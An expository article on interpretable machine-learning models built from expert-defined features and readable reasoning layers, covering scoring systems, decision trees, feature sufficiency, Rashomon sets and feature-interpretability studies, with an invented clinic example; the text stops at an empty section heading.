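# Interpretable models built on expert-defined features and readable reasoning layers, and their limitations

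## How expert features and a readable reasoning layer make a model

An interpretable model is a predictive model whose workings a person can follow without a second program to explain them. One old way to build such a model is to have people who know a field, such as physicians or loan officers, describe each case by a short list of facts in their own vocabulary. A procedure simple enough to check by hand, such as a points table or a set of rules, then turns those facts into a decision. The sociologist Ernest Burgess built a points table in 1928 to predict which prisoners would violate parole. Physicians have written hundreds of them since, and lenders and courts also use them.

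The data before anyone has described it, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the text of a medical note, is the raw input. A feature is a quantity that somebody or something computes or records from the raw input and passes to the model. If its name and definition come from a person who knows the domain, it is an expert-defined feature. The part of the model that combines features into a decision is the reasoning layer. Put together, the model is

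y = g(φ(x))

where x is the raw input, φ turns it into features, g is the reasoning layer and y is the output. φ need not be software. A nurse who listens to a patient's chest and ticks a box marked "crackles" is carrying out part of φ.

Both the features and the reasoning layer have to be readable. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) make this a formal condition in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*. They require that a person be able to follow the decision logic and that every feature have a meaning the user already knows. Age and blood pressure meet the feature requirement but a single pixel doesn't, so for images, text and long signals somebody has to build features first. Guidotti and colleagues assume without argument that this can always be done.

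*Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), shows why a readable g is not enough. It compares two small decision trees for recognising handwritten digits, which were the same size and differed only in φ. The first used named features such as the number of corners, and a reader can see why corners would help to tell a 4 from a 7. The second used the brightness of individual pixels, chosen from 784. It was much more accurate, at 50%, but nobody looking at it could say why those pixels mattered.

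End-to-end learning drops the division between φ and g. A neural network maps x to y, and training adjusts all its weights together to reduce the error on examples. The network forms its own internal features, which no person has named. Training uses gradients, which measure how the error would change if each weight changed very slightly. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that decision trees do not fit this scheme. A tree's output jumps at a split, but a slight change in a feature usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient can't be used to improve φ. Builders of trees and rules have therefore mostly fixed φ beforehand, although some newer networks learn to detect the expert-named features from raw input.

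Post-hoc explanation leaves the end-to-end system unchanged and uses a separate method to explain a decision after the system has made it. Often the explanation is a second, simpler model fitted to the system's outputs.

### One patient and four reasoning layers

Suppose that a walk-in clinic has to decide which patients with a cough should have a chest X-ray for pneumonia. The example is invented, and so is every number in it. The raw input consists of a stethoscope recording, a thermometer reading and the signal from an oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood. The clinic's doctors define three yes/no features:

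- fever: a temperature of 38 °C or more
- low oxygen: a saturation below 92%
- crackles: a crackling sound when the patient breathes in

One patient has fever and crackles but not low oxygen, so φ(x) = (1, 0, 1), where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The clinic orders an X-ray whenever the risk of pneumonia reaches 20%.

A scoring system adds small whole-number points for features and gives a risk for each total. Let fever count 1 point, low oxygen 2 and crackles 2. The patient has 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 points. The usual conversion from points to risk is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

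risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(λ₀ + λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ + λ₃z₃)))

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three features, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are their points, and λ₀ is a constant that sets the risk of a patient with no points. With λ₀ = −4, the patient's risk is 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 26.9%, and she gets an X-ray. Clinic staff don't have to compute exponentials, because a row printed under the points table lists the risk for totals from 0 to 5: 1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0% and 73.1%.

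A decision tree arranges the same facts as questions in a fixed order. The first question in this clinic's tree is whether oxygen is low. If it is, the path ends there, at a point called a leaf. Of 50 past patients at that leaf, 20 had pneumonia, a risk of 40%. If oxygen is normal, the next question is whether the patient has crackles. Patients without crackles end at a leaf with a risk of 3%. For those with crackles, the last question is whether they have a fever. In this group, 12 of the 40 past patients with fever had pneumonia (30%), compared with 8% of those without. The current patient has normal oxygen, crackles and a fever, so her risk is 30%.

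Each path from the first question to a leaf amounts to a rule, and this tree has four. Guidotti and colleagues write the prediction as a sum over paths,

g(z) = Σₖ 1[z meets every condition on path k] · rₖ

where rₖ is the value stored at the leaf of path k and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Since exactly one path fits any given patient, the sum always has one live term. In a general set of rules several may fit the same patient at once, and the builder must add a voting scheme to settle the conflict.

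An additive model sums one curve per feature. The version with pair terms also has a few curves for features taken two at a time:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + fₘ(zₘ) + Σ fⱼₖ(zⱼ, zₖ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of pneumonia divided by the chance of no pneumonia, and the logistic function converts them back into a risk. With yes/no features, each curve takes only two values. In this example, β₀ is −3.6, and fever adds 0.8, low oxygen 2.1 and crackles 1.5, each adding nothing when absent. One pair term adds another 0.6 when fever and crackles occur together. The patient has fever and crackles but not low oxygen, so the total is −3.6 + 0.8 + 0 + 1.5 + 0.6 = −0.7, a risk of 33.2%. Without the pair term, the risk would be 21.4%.

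This form is more useful when features are measured quantities. If the clinic passed on the temperature itself, f₁ would be a curve, perhaps flat up to 38 °C and rising above it, and a doctor could inspect it as a graph. A scoring system is the simplest model of this form, in which every curve is a straight line with a whole-number slope and there are no pair terms.

The last layer consists of if-then rules and an inference engine, a general program that applies them. Suppose a clinic writes three rules. (1) If a patient has fever and crackles, suspect a lung infection. (2) If a lung infection is suspected, order an X-ray. (3) If a lung infection is suspected and oxygen is low, admit the patient. The engine keeps a list of known facts, at first "fever", "crackles" and "oxygen normal", and compares every rule's conditions with it. Rule 1 matches, so the engine adds "lung infection suspected"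 to the list. Rule 2 then matches, and the engine outputs an X-ray order. Rule 3 doesn't match because oxygen is normal. This process is called forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a goal, here "order an X-ray", finds the rule that concludes it, and works back to recorded facts. In both cases the chain of rules is also a record of the reasoning, but this layer doesn't produce a probability.

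All four layers lead to an X-ray for this patient. They part company over another one, who has low oxygen and nothing else.

| Reasoning layer | Fever and crackles | Low oxygen only |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring system | 3 points, 26.9%: X-ray | 2 points, 11.9%: no X-ray |
| Decision tree | 30%: X-ray | 40%: X-ray |
| Additive model with one pair term | 33.2%: X-ray | 18.2%: no X-ray |
| Chained rules | X-ray | no X-ray |

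So the decision depends on the choice of g as well as the features. But the disagreement is easy to trace. A doctor who thinks the second patient should not be sent home can see that no rule covers low oxygen without fever and crackles, and can add one.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives rules of thumb for choosing a model form to suit the data. It recommends trees and rule lists for categorical data whose features interact in complicated ways, and additive models for continuous data whose features interact at most in pairs, such as large sets of medical records. Scoring systems suit medicine and criminal justice because users can memorise them.

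### What experts write and what an algorithm fits

Doctors could have picked every number in the example by judgement, as a panel of experts did for CHADS₂, a stroke risk score. The panel chose the features and the points: one each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke or transient ischemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain). The printed risk runs from 1.9% at 0 points to 18.2% at 6. The builders of the first expert systems, in the 1970s, also wrote their rules by hand.

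In most modern systems, people choose the features and an algorithm learns the reasoning layer from past cases. Rudin and colleagues describe the general method as searching a family of models for the one that minimizes average error plus a penalty for being hard to read, while meeting any strict requirements of the domain.

For scoring systems Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, fill in the recipe exactly. Given n past cases with features zᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, coded +1 for patients who had the disease and −1 for those who did not, choose the points λ that minimise

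(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ · λ·zᵢ)) + C₀ · (number of non-zero points)

where every λⱼ must be a whole number in a small range such as −5 to 5. In this formula λ·zᵢ is the total score of case i, including the constant λ₀, which escapes the penalty.

The first term is the logistic loss, which is largest for confident mistakes. For the patient above, whose predicted risk is 26.9%, the loss is 1.31 if she has pneumonia and 0.31 if she does not. The second term keeps the table short by adding a penalty of C₀ for each feature. At C₀ = 0.01, a feature stays in the table only if it lowers the average loss by at least 0.01.

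The whole numbers make the search hard. With three features and a constant, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 possible tables in that range, and a laptop can try them all. With twenty features, there are about 7 × 10²¹. A common shortcut is to fit an ordinary logistic regression, which allows decimal weights, and then round them. Ustun and Rudin warn that rounding can spoil calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, in ways that are hard to repair.

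Their own algorithm searches the whole-number tables directly. The logistic loss is bowl-shaped, so a flat plane that touches it at one point lies below it everywhere else, and together such planes give a lower bound on the loss. The algorithm divides the possible tables into regions, uses the planes to compute the lowest value that any table in each region could reach, and discards regions that cannot contain a better table than the best found so far. It adds a plane at each new whole-number table it finds, which tightens the bound. When the bound meets the value of the best table, the search ends with a proof that no permitted table does better on the training data. On an artificial dataset with 20 features and 50,000 cases, an older method of this type stalled and had produced only a poor table after six hours. The new algorithm came within 10% of the optimum in nine minutes and found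 the optimum in 234 minutes.

The proof helps whoever builds the model diagnose poor predictions. If the best possible table still predicts badly, either the requirements were too strict or the features do not hold enough information, and a better search would not help. When a panel writes a score by hand and it performs badly, nobody can tell whether the cause is the requirements, the features or the way the panel built the score.

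Expert judgement also enters the learned layer through requirements that the builder can impose, and Ustun and Rudin list several. The builder can require the table to have between five and ten features, to use no more than three age cut-offs, or to include hypertension if it includes sex. The builder can also require a predicted risk of at least 90% for patients in a certain group, or limit how far the rates of positive predictions for two groups may differ. The algorithm then finds the best table that meets the requirements.

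Rule lists can come from a similar search. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that the CORELS algorithm learned in under a minute from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. CORELS minimises the share of training cases that the list gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each rule, so at λ = 0.01 a further rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point. The result looks like a rule of thumb from an experienced officer, which is what Rudin wants. She mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build a scoring system by adding, dropping and rounding variables himself before Ustun and Rudin's method, released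 as RiskSLIM, helped him with it.

For every algorithm in this group, people must define what counts as a prior offence or a fever. Rudin lists the need for domain expertise among the main drawbacks of interpretable models, because the builder needs it to construct the features and to decide what "interpretable" should mean in the domain.

### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

Rudin's essay is the best-known argument for using such models in high-stakes decisions, like those about bail, parole and medical treatment. She argues against building a black box, a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret, and then adding a post-hoc explanation.

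"Explanations must be wrong," she writes. An explanation that matched everything the original model computes would be equivalent to that model, and the original would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They argue that most available methods are at best reliable near a single case and misleading about the model as a whole.

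Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs almost perfectly can rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight in it, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS does not appear to be linear. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a linear approximation can give weight to race even if the original model never uses it. She does not claim to know that COMPAS is free of such dependence. Nobody outside the company can check because the formula is secret, whereas a published points table would let anyone check in a minute.

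Some explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show where the evidence lay but not how the network used it.

She also points out that a judge often knows something the model leaves out. COMPAS, for example, omits the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who cannot see the formula may not realise that they have to add it. She adds that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which people type in by hand. If they mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. Typing errors would be just as much of a problem for a readable model with 130 inputs.

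The main argument proves that a simplified stand-in differs from the original somewhere, but not by how much, and the 90% figure is an illustration, not a measurement. It also doesn't rule out explanations that claim less. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) shares the worry that people will tune post-hoc explanations to be plausible and end up with misleading ones, but he notes that humans explain their own decisions after the fact too, and that such explanations can still be informative. The main argument favours a readable model only where one exists that predicts about as well, which Rudin believes is nearly always the case for high-stakes problems. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary for advertising,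 or where a person can easily check and correct the output.

The form y = g(φ(x)) also limits Rudin's guarantee that a readable model supplies its own explanation, faithful to what it computes. For the points table, this guarantee holds only from the features onward. If a neural network produces the entry "crackles" from a sound recording, the reader can see how the table uses the entry but not how the network produced it, and any explanation of that step is again post-hoc.

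### What it means to understand a model

Lipton's paper describes how readable a model is using three levels of transparency, based on whether a person understands the whole model, its parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

A whole model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The clinic's points table passes easily. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but the limits of human capacity keep the ambiguity from stretching very far. He also distinguishes the size of the model from the amount of computation needed for one prediction. A tree with ten levels of questions may have 1,024 leaves, too many to survey, but any one patient needs only ten answers, so a single decision is easy to simulate even though the whole model is not.

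So no type of model is inherently readable. A linear model with thousands of weights, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who want their models to be simulatable therefore cap their size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of current interpretable models, limits the depth of its decision trees for this reason.

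The second level, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. A tree node labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this requirement, but heavily engineered or anonymous inputs do not, even in a simple formula. Lipton warns that even a clear weight on a clear feature can mislead, because its value depends on which other features the model includes. In a model of flu risk, the weight of vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Vaccinated people are more often old or frail, so a model without those features can make vaccination appear to raise the risk of flu.

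The third level, algorithmic transparency, is about training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a single solution, even on new data, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Later authors have used the term more loosely, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies it to any model whose mathematical path from input to output can be inspected.

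*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats the levels as nested, so every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions do not require this. A person can work through a points table by hand without knowing what its rows mean, for example if they are labelled "feature 17" and "feature 42". CHADS₂ is simulatable, but it has no training algorithm to be transparent about because a panel devised it through deliberation.

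The levels can also conflict. Lipton observes that linear models often match deep networks only after heavy engineering of their inputs. A builder who does this for accuracy keeps the simple formula and the well-understood training procedure but gives up features that a doctor would recognise.

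## What theory says about sufficient features

All four reasoning layers in the clinic example start from the same three features, so none of them can use anything the doctors left out. A feature set φ is sufficient if it keeps everything in the raw input x that bears on the answer y. Formally, P(y | x) = P(y | φ(x)) for every x, so someone who has the features would learn nothing more about the answer from the original recording or image.

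### The lowest possible error

Suppose that somebody knew the true probabilities and could pick the best rule of any kind. The lowest error rate they could reach from the raw input is never above the lowest they could reach from the features:

min over h of P(h(x) ≠ y) ≤ min over g of P(g(φ(x)) ≠ y)

The inequality holds because any rule g applied to φ(x) is also a rule on x: compute φ, then apply g. The rules on the right are therefore a subset of the rules on the left, so the best rule on the right can't beat the best rule on the left. If φ is sufficient, the more probable answer given x is also the more probable answer given φ(x), so the two best rules make the same choices and the two sides are equal.

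Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the inequality for problems with two possible answers. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) derives it for features of images and answers the objection that people build features to make a problem simpler. The inequality still holds when a penalty for complexity is added to the quantity being minimised, provided the penalty counts the work of computing φ as well as g.

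The same result has a form in terms of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Because φ(x) comes from x alone,

I(x; y) = I(φ(x); y) + I(x; y | φ(x))

The last term is the information about the answer that remains in the raw input once the features are known. It cannot be negative, so I(x; y) ≥ I(φ(x); y). This is the data processing inequality, and its two sides are equal exactly when φ is sufficient.

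A feature can lose information without raising the error rate. If it groups patients who have a 60% risk of pneumonia with patients who have a 90% risk, the best guess for both is still "pneumonia", so the error rate stays the same. But a doctor who needs to know the risk can no longer tell the two groups apart using that feature.

### A clash worked by hand

A clash is a pair of cases with the same feature values but different correct answers. The clinic's records contain many, since of the 40 past patients with fever, crackles and normal oxygen, 12 had pneumonia and 28 did not.

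In a larger invented group, 100 patients have identical features and 70 of them had a bad outcome. The reasoning layer receives the same input for every patient, so it has to give the same output. If it predicts a bad outcome, it is wrong 30 times, and if it predicts a good one, it is wrong 70 times. Tossing a fair coin for each patient gives 50 errors on average. A points table, a tree and a neural network with a billion weights therefore all make at least 30 errors.

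Now a doctor thinks of a further yes/no feature, which splits the group like this:

| New feature | Bad outcome | Good outcome | Best prediction | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 65 | 5 | bad | 5 |
| Absent | 5 | 25 | good | 5 |

The minimum number of errors falls from 30 to 10. The uncertainty about each patient's outcome falls from 0.88 to 0.45 bits, so the new feature carries 0.43 bits of information about the outcome. Removing the remaining 10 errors would take another feature, because no change to g can remove them.

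A feature's value also depends on the decision it informs. The clinic's 20% threshold for an X-ray amounts to treating a missed case as four times as bad as a needless X-ray. Counting each needless X-ray as a loss of 1, the best policy before the split is to X-ray everyone, for a total loss of 30. After the split, patients without the new feature have a risk of 5 in 30, or 16.7%, which is below the threshold, so they go home. The five missed cases among them add up to a loss of 20, and the five needless X-rays in the other group bring the total to 25. The feature therefore reduces the loss by only a sixth, although it reduced the number of errors by two thirds.

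A builder can do the same calculation for a whole dataset by grouping cases with identical features, counting the rarer outcome in each group and adding up the counts. No reasoning layer can make fewer errors than this total on those cases, whereas the proof that Ustun and Rudin's algorithm provides covers only the permitted points tables. If the best table reaches this minimum, a more complicated g cannot make fewer errors on the same data.

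### How to tell that a feature is missing

Clashes show whether the features are sufficient when every label is correct, the raw input determines the answer, and the builder can examine every case. A single clash then proves that the features are insufficient, and finding none among all the cases proves that they are sufficient. Some chess endgames meet these conditions, because a computer can list every position and work out its result. Ross Quinlan, who built classifiers for such endgames, called features that leave clashes "inadequate".

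The absence of clashes in a sample is only weak evidence that the features are sufficient. Twenty yes/no features have about a million possible combinations. If each of 1,000 patients were equally likely to have any combination, we would expect only about 0.5 pairs with identical features, so clashes would be rare even if all twenty features were irrelevant.

A clash can also mislead when labels are noisy. The doctors may have overlooked a feature, but it is also possible that a clerk recorded the wrong outcome, or that the outcome depended on something that happened after the examination and left no trace in the raw input. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, cite reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. If the features completely determined the outcome and all 100 patients in the example truly had a bad one,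 labelling errors alone, at the upper end of that range, would produce about 38 apparent good outcomes, more than the example's 30.

Experts cannot use the feature table to tell these causes apart, because it looks the same in each case. They have to go back to the raw input and look for a difference between the records of the 30 patients and those of the 70. Then they need to check any difference they find on new patients, because if they try enough candidates, some will separate the two groups by luck. Training a model on the raw input also helps. If it predicts new cases better than any rule on the features could, the features omit something. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, since the model may have had too few examples.

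### Why a small set of features can still win

The inequality compares the best possible rules, but nobody knows these in advance. A builder has to estimate a rule from a limited number of cases. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse what this does to readable models by splitting the error of a learned model into two parts:

error = (lowest error in the model class) + (error of the learned model − lowest error in the model class)

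Approximation error is the error that remains even with the best rule in the class. Estimation error comes from having too little data to identify that rule. Dziugaite and colleagues treat interpretability as a requirement that restricts the full class to a subset people can read. Fixing φ also restricts the class, because it allows only rules of the form g(φ(x)). Such restrictions can never reduce approximation error, but they can reduce estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in one sample.

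With m training cases, the standard bound on estimation error is of the order of

√((V + log(1/δ)) / m)

where δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. For a weighted sum of three features plus a constant, V is 4. Large neural networks have a far larger V. When m is far above the V of the full class, estimation error is small everywhere, and the readable class can at best tie. With moderate data, the readable class may have so much less estimation error that it comes out ahead.

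Dziugaite and colleagues add an important exception. If the full class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to V/m, without the square root. Leaving out constants, a class with V = 10,000 and a million cases then has an estimation error of about 1%. A class with V = 100 whose best model is far from perfect still has the slower rate, √(100/1,000,000), which is also 1%, so the hundredfold reduction in complexity doesn't lower the estimation error.

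Turgeman and Tirer work out a case in which one can see the numbers. Two equally common groups differ in their average values on d measurements, and every measurement carries the same amount of random noise. The classifier averages N training cases from each group and assigns a new case to the group with the nearer average. S is the squared distance from either group's average to the midpoint between them, divided by the noise variance. The error is approximately

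Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4S·N²)) )

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. They then compress the d measurements to k without losing any of the difference between the groups. The formula stays the same, with k in place of d, so for any finite N the error falls. The reason is that every measurement adds some random error to the estimated averages, including the measurements that have no bearing on the answer. As N grows, this effect disappears and the error approaches Q(√S) for any number of measurements.

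The table applies the formula with S = 2.25. In the last row, the compression is lossy and S drops by a third. Turgeman and Tirer do not discuss this case, but the formula covers it.

| Measurements per case | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (raw input) | 26.1% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| 1,000, nothing lost | 20.2% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| 100, nothing lost | 8.8% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
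| 100, a third of S lost | 14.5% | 11.1% | 11.0% |

Even the insufficient set of 100 measurements is far better than the raw input with 100 cases per group, but it is clearly worse with 10,000 cases per group, and more data will hardly improve it. The percentages are less reliable for 100 measurements than for 2,000, because the approximation improves with the number of measurements.

The compression in this model can be learned from unlabelled cases, and no expert chose its measurements. Turgeman and Tirer also tested the idea on small photographs with added noise. They trained a neural network to classify the photographs, either with the noise left in or after a second network had cleaned them. Cleaning reduced the error, most of all for medium-sized training sets. But the second network was trained on 15,000 clean images that were not used to train the classifier, so part of the gain may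 come from those extra images. Expert-defined features could help in a similar way, since a doctor's definition of "crackles" draws on far more patients than one clinic's records contain.

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) claim that the advantage is much larger for systems that must almost never fail, such as self-driving cars. Suppose an accident requires three things to go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million, and each is at most 1.1 times as likely when the others have gone wrong. The probability of an accident is then at most 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, roughly 16 million examples without any failure are enough to establish all three rates with 95% confidence. Confirming the same accident rate by testing an end-to-end system as a whole would take on the order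 of 10¹⁸ examples.

The argument depends entirely on the factor of 1.1. Fog can both blind a camera and make other drivers behave dangerously, and measuring how often such failures coincide would require the rare cases that the method is meant to avoid collecting. Both researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and had a commercial interest in the question.

A looser parallel comes from research on programs that generate an answer in many steps, where labelling the intermediate steps is somewhat like having an expert label the features. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the training examples include the correct intermediate steps, the number of examples needed does not depend on the number of steps. With only final answers, it can grow in proportion to the number of steps. But intermediate quantities are only worth learning if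 they make the answer easier to reach. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of problems in which the final answer is the same whichever function generates the steps, so learning the answer takes no examples, while learning the individual steps can take arbitrarily many.

A readable model may also be harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a model with three rules over n yes/no features, which predicts "yes" if all the conditions of at least one rule hold. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fast algorithm can reliably find such a model, even when one fits the data perfectly. A fast algorithm does exist for finding an equivalent model written as one long list of conditions, all of which must hold, where each condition is satisfied when at least one of three facts holds. For 20 features, however,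 the algorithm must choose from 64,000 candidate conditions, and the resulting list may be too long for anyone to read.

### Rashomon sets

As *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) puts the matter, a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, try to explain why, as Rudin believes, it usually does contain one. They study the Rashomon set, which consists of all models in a class whose error is close to the best in that class:

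{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

F is the class, L is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the tolerance. At θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon ratio is the size of the set divided by the size of the whole class.

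The argument is that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Take a large class, such as all linear models with decimal weights, and a simple class inside it, such as scoring systems. Suppose that at least one simple model has a true error within γ of the best in the large class. Then, with high probability, the best simple model's error on n training cases is at most

(lowest true error in the large class) + γ + b·√(log(1/ε) / (2n))

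where b is the largest possible loss on one case and ε is the chance that the bound fails. To show how the ratio matters, Semenova and her co-authors imagine drawing the simple models at random from a class of 100,000. If 1% of the class is good, drawing 526 models is enough for the guarantee to hold with a probability of 99%. If only 0.1% is good, it takes 5,156.

Scoring systems are not a random draw from the linear models, and Semenova and colleagues concede that this setup is artificial. They therefore offer a second argument, which requires that every good model has a simple model close to it and that small changes to the model change the loss only slightly. They also admit that nobody can check whether the true Rashomon set contains a simple model, because this depends on errors on unseen cases. They suggest that if several very different algorithms reach about the same accuracy on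 a dataset, this is an indirect sign that the Rashomon set may be large and that a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

The 2023 paper on noise proposes a reason why Rashomon ratios are often large for data about people. Whether somebody commits a crime within two years depends partly on events that no record contains. Random errors in the labels make a model's measured performance more variable. For a model with a true error rate of 10%, flipping 20% of the labels raises the measured error to 26% and the variance of the loss from 0.09 to 0.19. With more variance, models that look good in training do worse on new cases. Analysts who see this on held-out data switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees, in which a larger fraction of the models is good.

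Semenova and colleagues confirmed the last step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. In a separate experiment on 12 datasets, they flipped up to a quarter of the labels and counted all the good trees of a fixed depth. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise, so the ratio can grow even if the analyst keeps the same model class. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

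All of this holds only for a given set of features and a given model class. In the example of the 100 patients, a black box trained on the original features makes 30 errors, and so does a one-line rule that predicts a bad outcome for everyone. Both make three times as many errors as a model with the further feature. Leaving out a feature makes outcomes look noisier, which by this argument makes simple models more competitive. So a tie between a scoring system and a neural network on the same table is no evidence that the table contains everything relevant.

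Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, go further than Rudin and call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". Among other things, they require the values of an interpretable model's human-named concepts to determine its output. A model that meets this requirement is subject to the inequality for fixed features, whatever its design. To recover full expressive power, they add a residual model alongside the interpretable one. Any accuracy beyond what the concepts allow has to come from information they leave out.

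A short sufficient feature set always exists in a trivial sense. For a yes/no outcome, the single number P(y = 1 | x), the patient's true risk given the entire raw input, is sufficient. But no doctor can write down how to compute it, and a model that used it would give the reader no reasoning to follow. The theorems take φ as given. They don't limit how many named features a domain requires, and they can't show whether experts can put those features into words, which has to be tested by working with the experts.

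## Arguments over whether readable parts make an understandable model

When experts have found enough features and an algorithm has fitted a short reasoning layer to them, a reader can check every step of a prediction but may still not understand the model. The case for such models relies on two requirements set by Guidotti and colleagues, that the features be familiar and that a person be able to follow the decision logic.

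In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call a model interpretable if a person can follow or approximate its workings, and explainable if the person can also connect those workings to what the field already knows. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1, because the equation would have the same form. In their view, explainability always requires some interpretability, since a person has to find a part of the model before saying what it corresponds to. Models that are interpretable but not explainable are relatively common.

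### Simple formulas on opaque features

A regression is a weighted sum of features, much like the clinic's points table, and people often cite it as a model that anyone can read. Lipton questioned this reputation in 2016. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) gives a counterexample: a short linear model whose inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses as its internal features. A reader who is told that the risk rises by 0.7 for each unit of "dimension 212" cannot work out anything about the patient from it.

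Features that people wrote themselves can also cause this trouble. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that helps social workers decide whether to investigate a report of possible child abuse. The model is a regression on more than 400 hand-made features, drawn from demographic data, criminal records and earlier referrals, and it gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. In user studies, the social workers saw how much each feature had contributed to the score. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed to the social workers irrelevant to the risk.

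All of these features were interpretable by the usual definition, because people had selected them and worded them in plain language. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that used the phrase "interpretable feature" or an equivalent. Of the 49 that claimed to produce such features, only 18 gave a concrete definition.

Their own taxonomy replaces the single word with several properties and links these to the people who need them. Developers mainly need features that the model can accept as input and that correlate with the outcome. Decision makers, such as social workers and doctors, usually need features that are readable, human-worded, understandable or meaningful, and some of these properties presuppose others. The child-welfare examples show why one word won't do. The sibling feature is in words but hard to understand, while food aid is easy to understand but had no evident meaning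 for the decision. Four other projects by the same researchers brought up further needs:

| Field | What the model used | What the users needed |
|---|---|---|
| Online courses | grades, hours of video watched, number of posts | broader concepts such as "participation", and a way to see what went into them |
| Cybersecurity | counts of failed requests, randomness of domain names | the log entries behind the numbers |
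| Heart surgery | summaries of signals over time | the original signals |
| Satellite monitoring | sensor readings with gaps filled in | a mark on every value that was not a real measurement |

Teachers wanted more abstract features than the model used, while surgeons and security analysts wanted features closer to the raw input. A builder therefore needs to know who will read the features in order to choose good ones.

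Preparing data for an algorithm can also make a readable feature unreadable. Builders often standardise a measurement by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the clinic's patients had an average temperature of 37.2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.8, a reading of 38.4 °C would enter the model as 1.5. Zytek and colleagues recommend reversing such steps before anyone sees an explanation. This does not reduce accuracy, because the model can still use 1.5 while the doctor reads 38.4 °C. They draw on one research group's experience, mostly with tables of data, and do not cover images or text.

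### The argument from names

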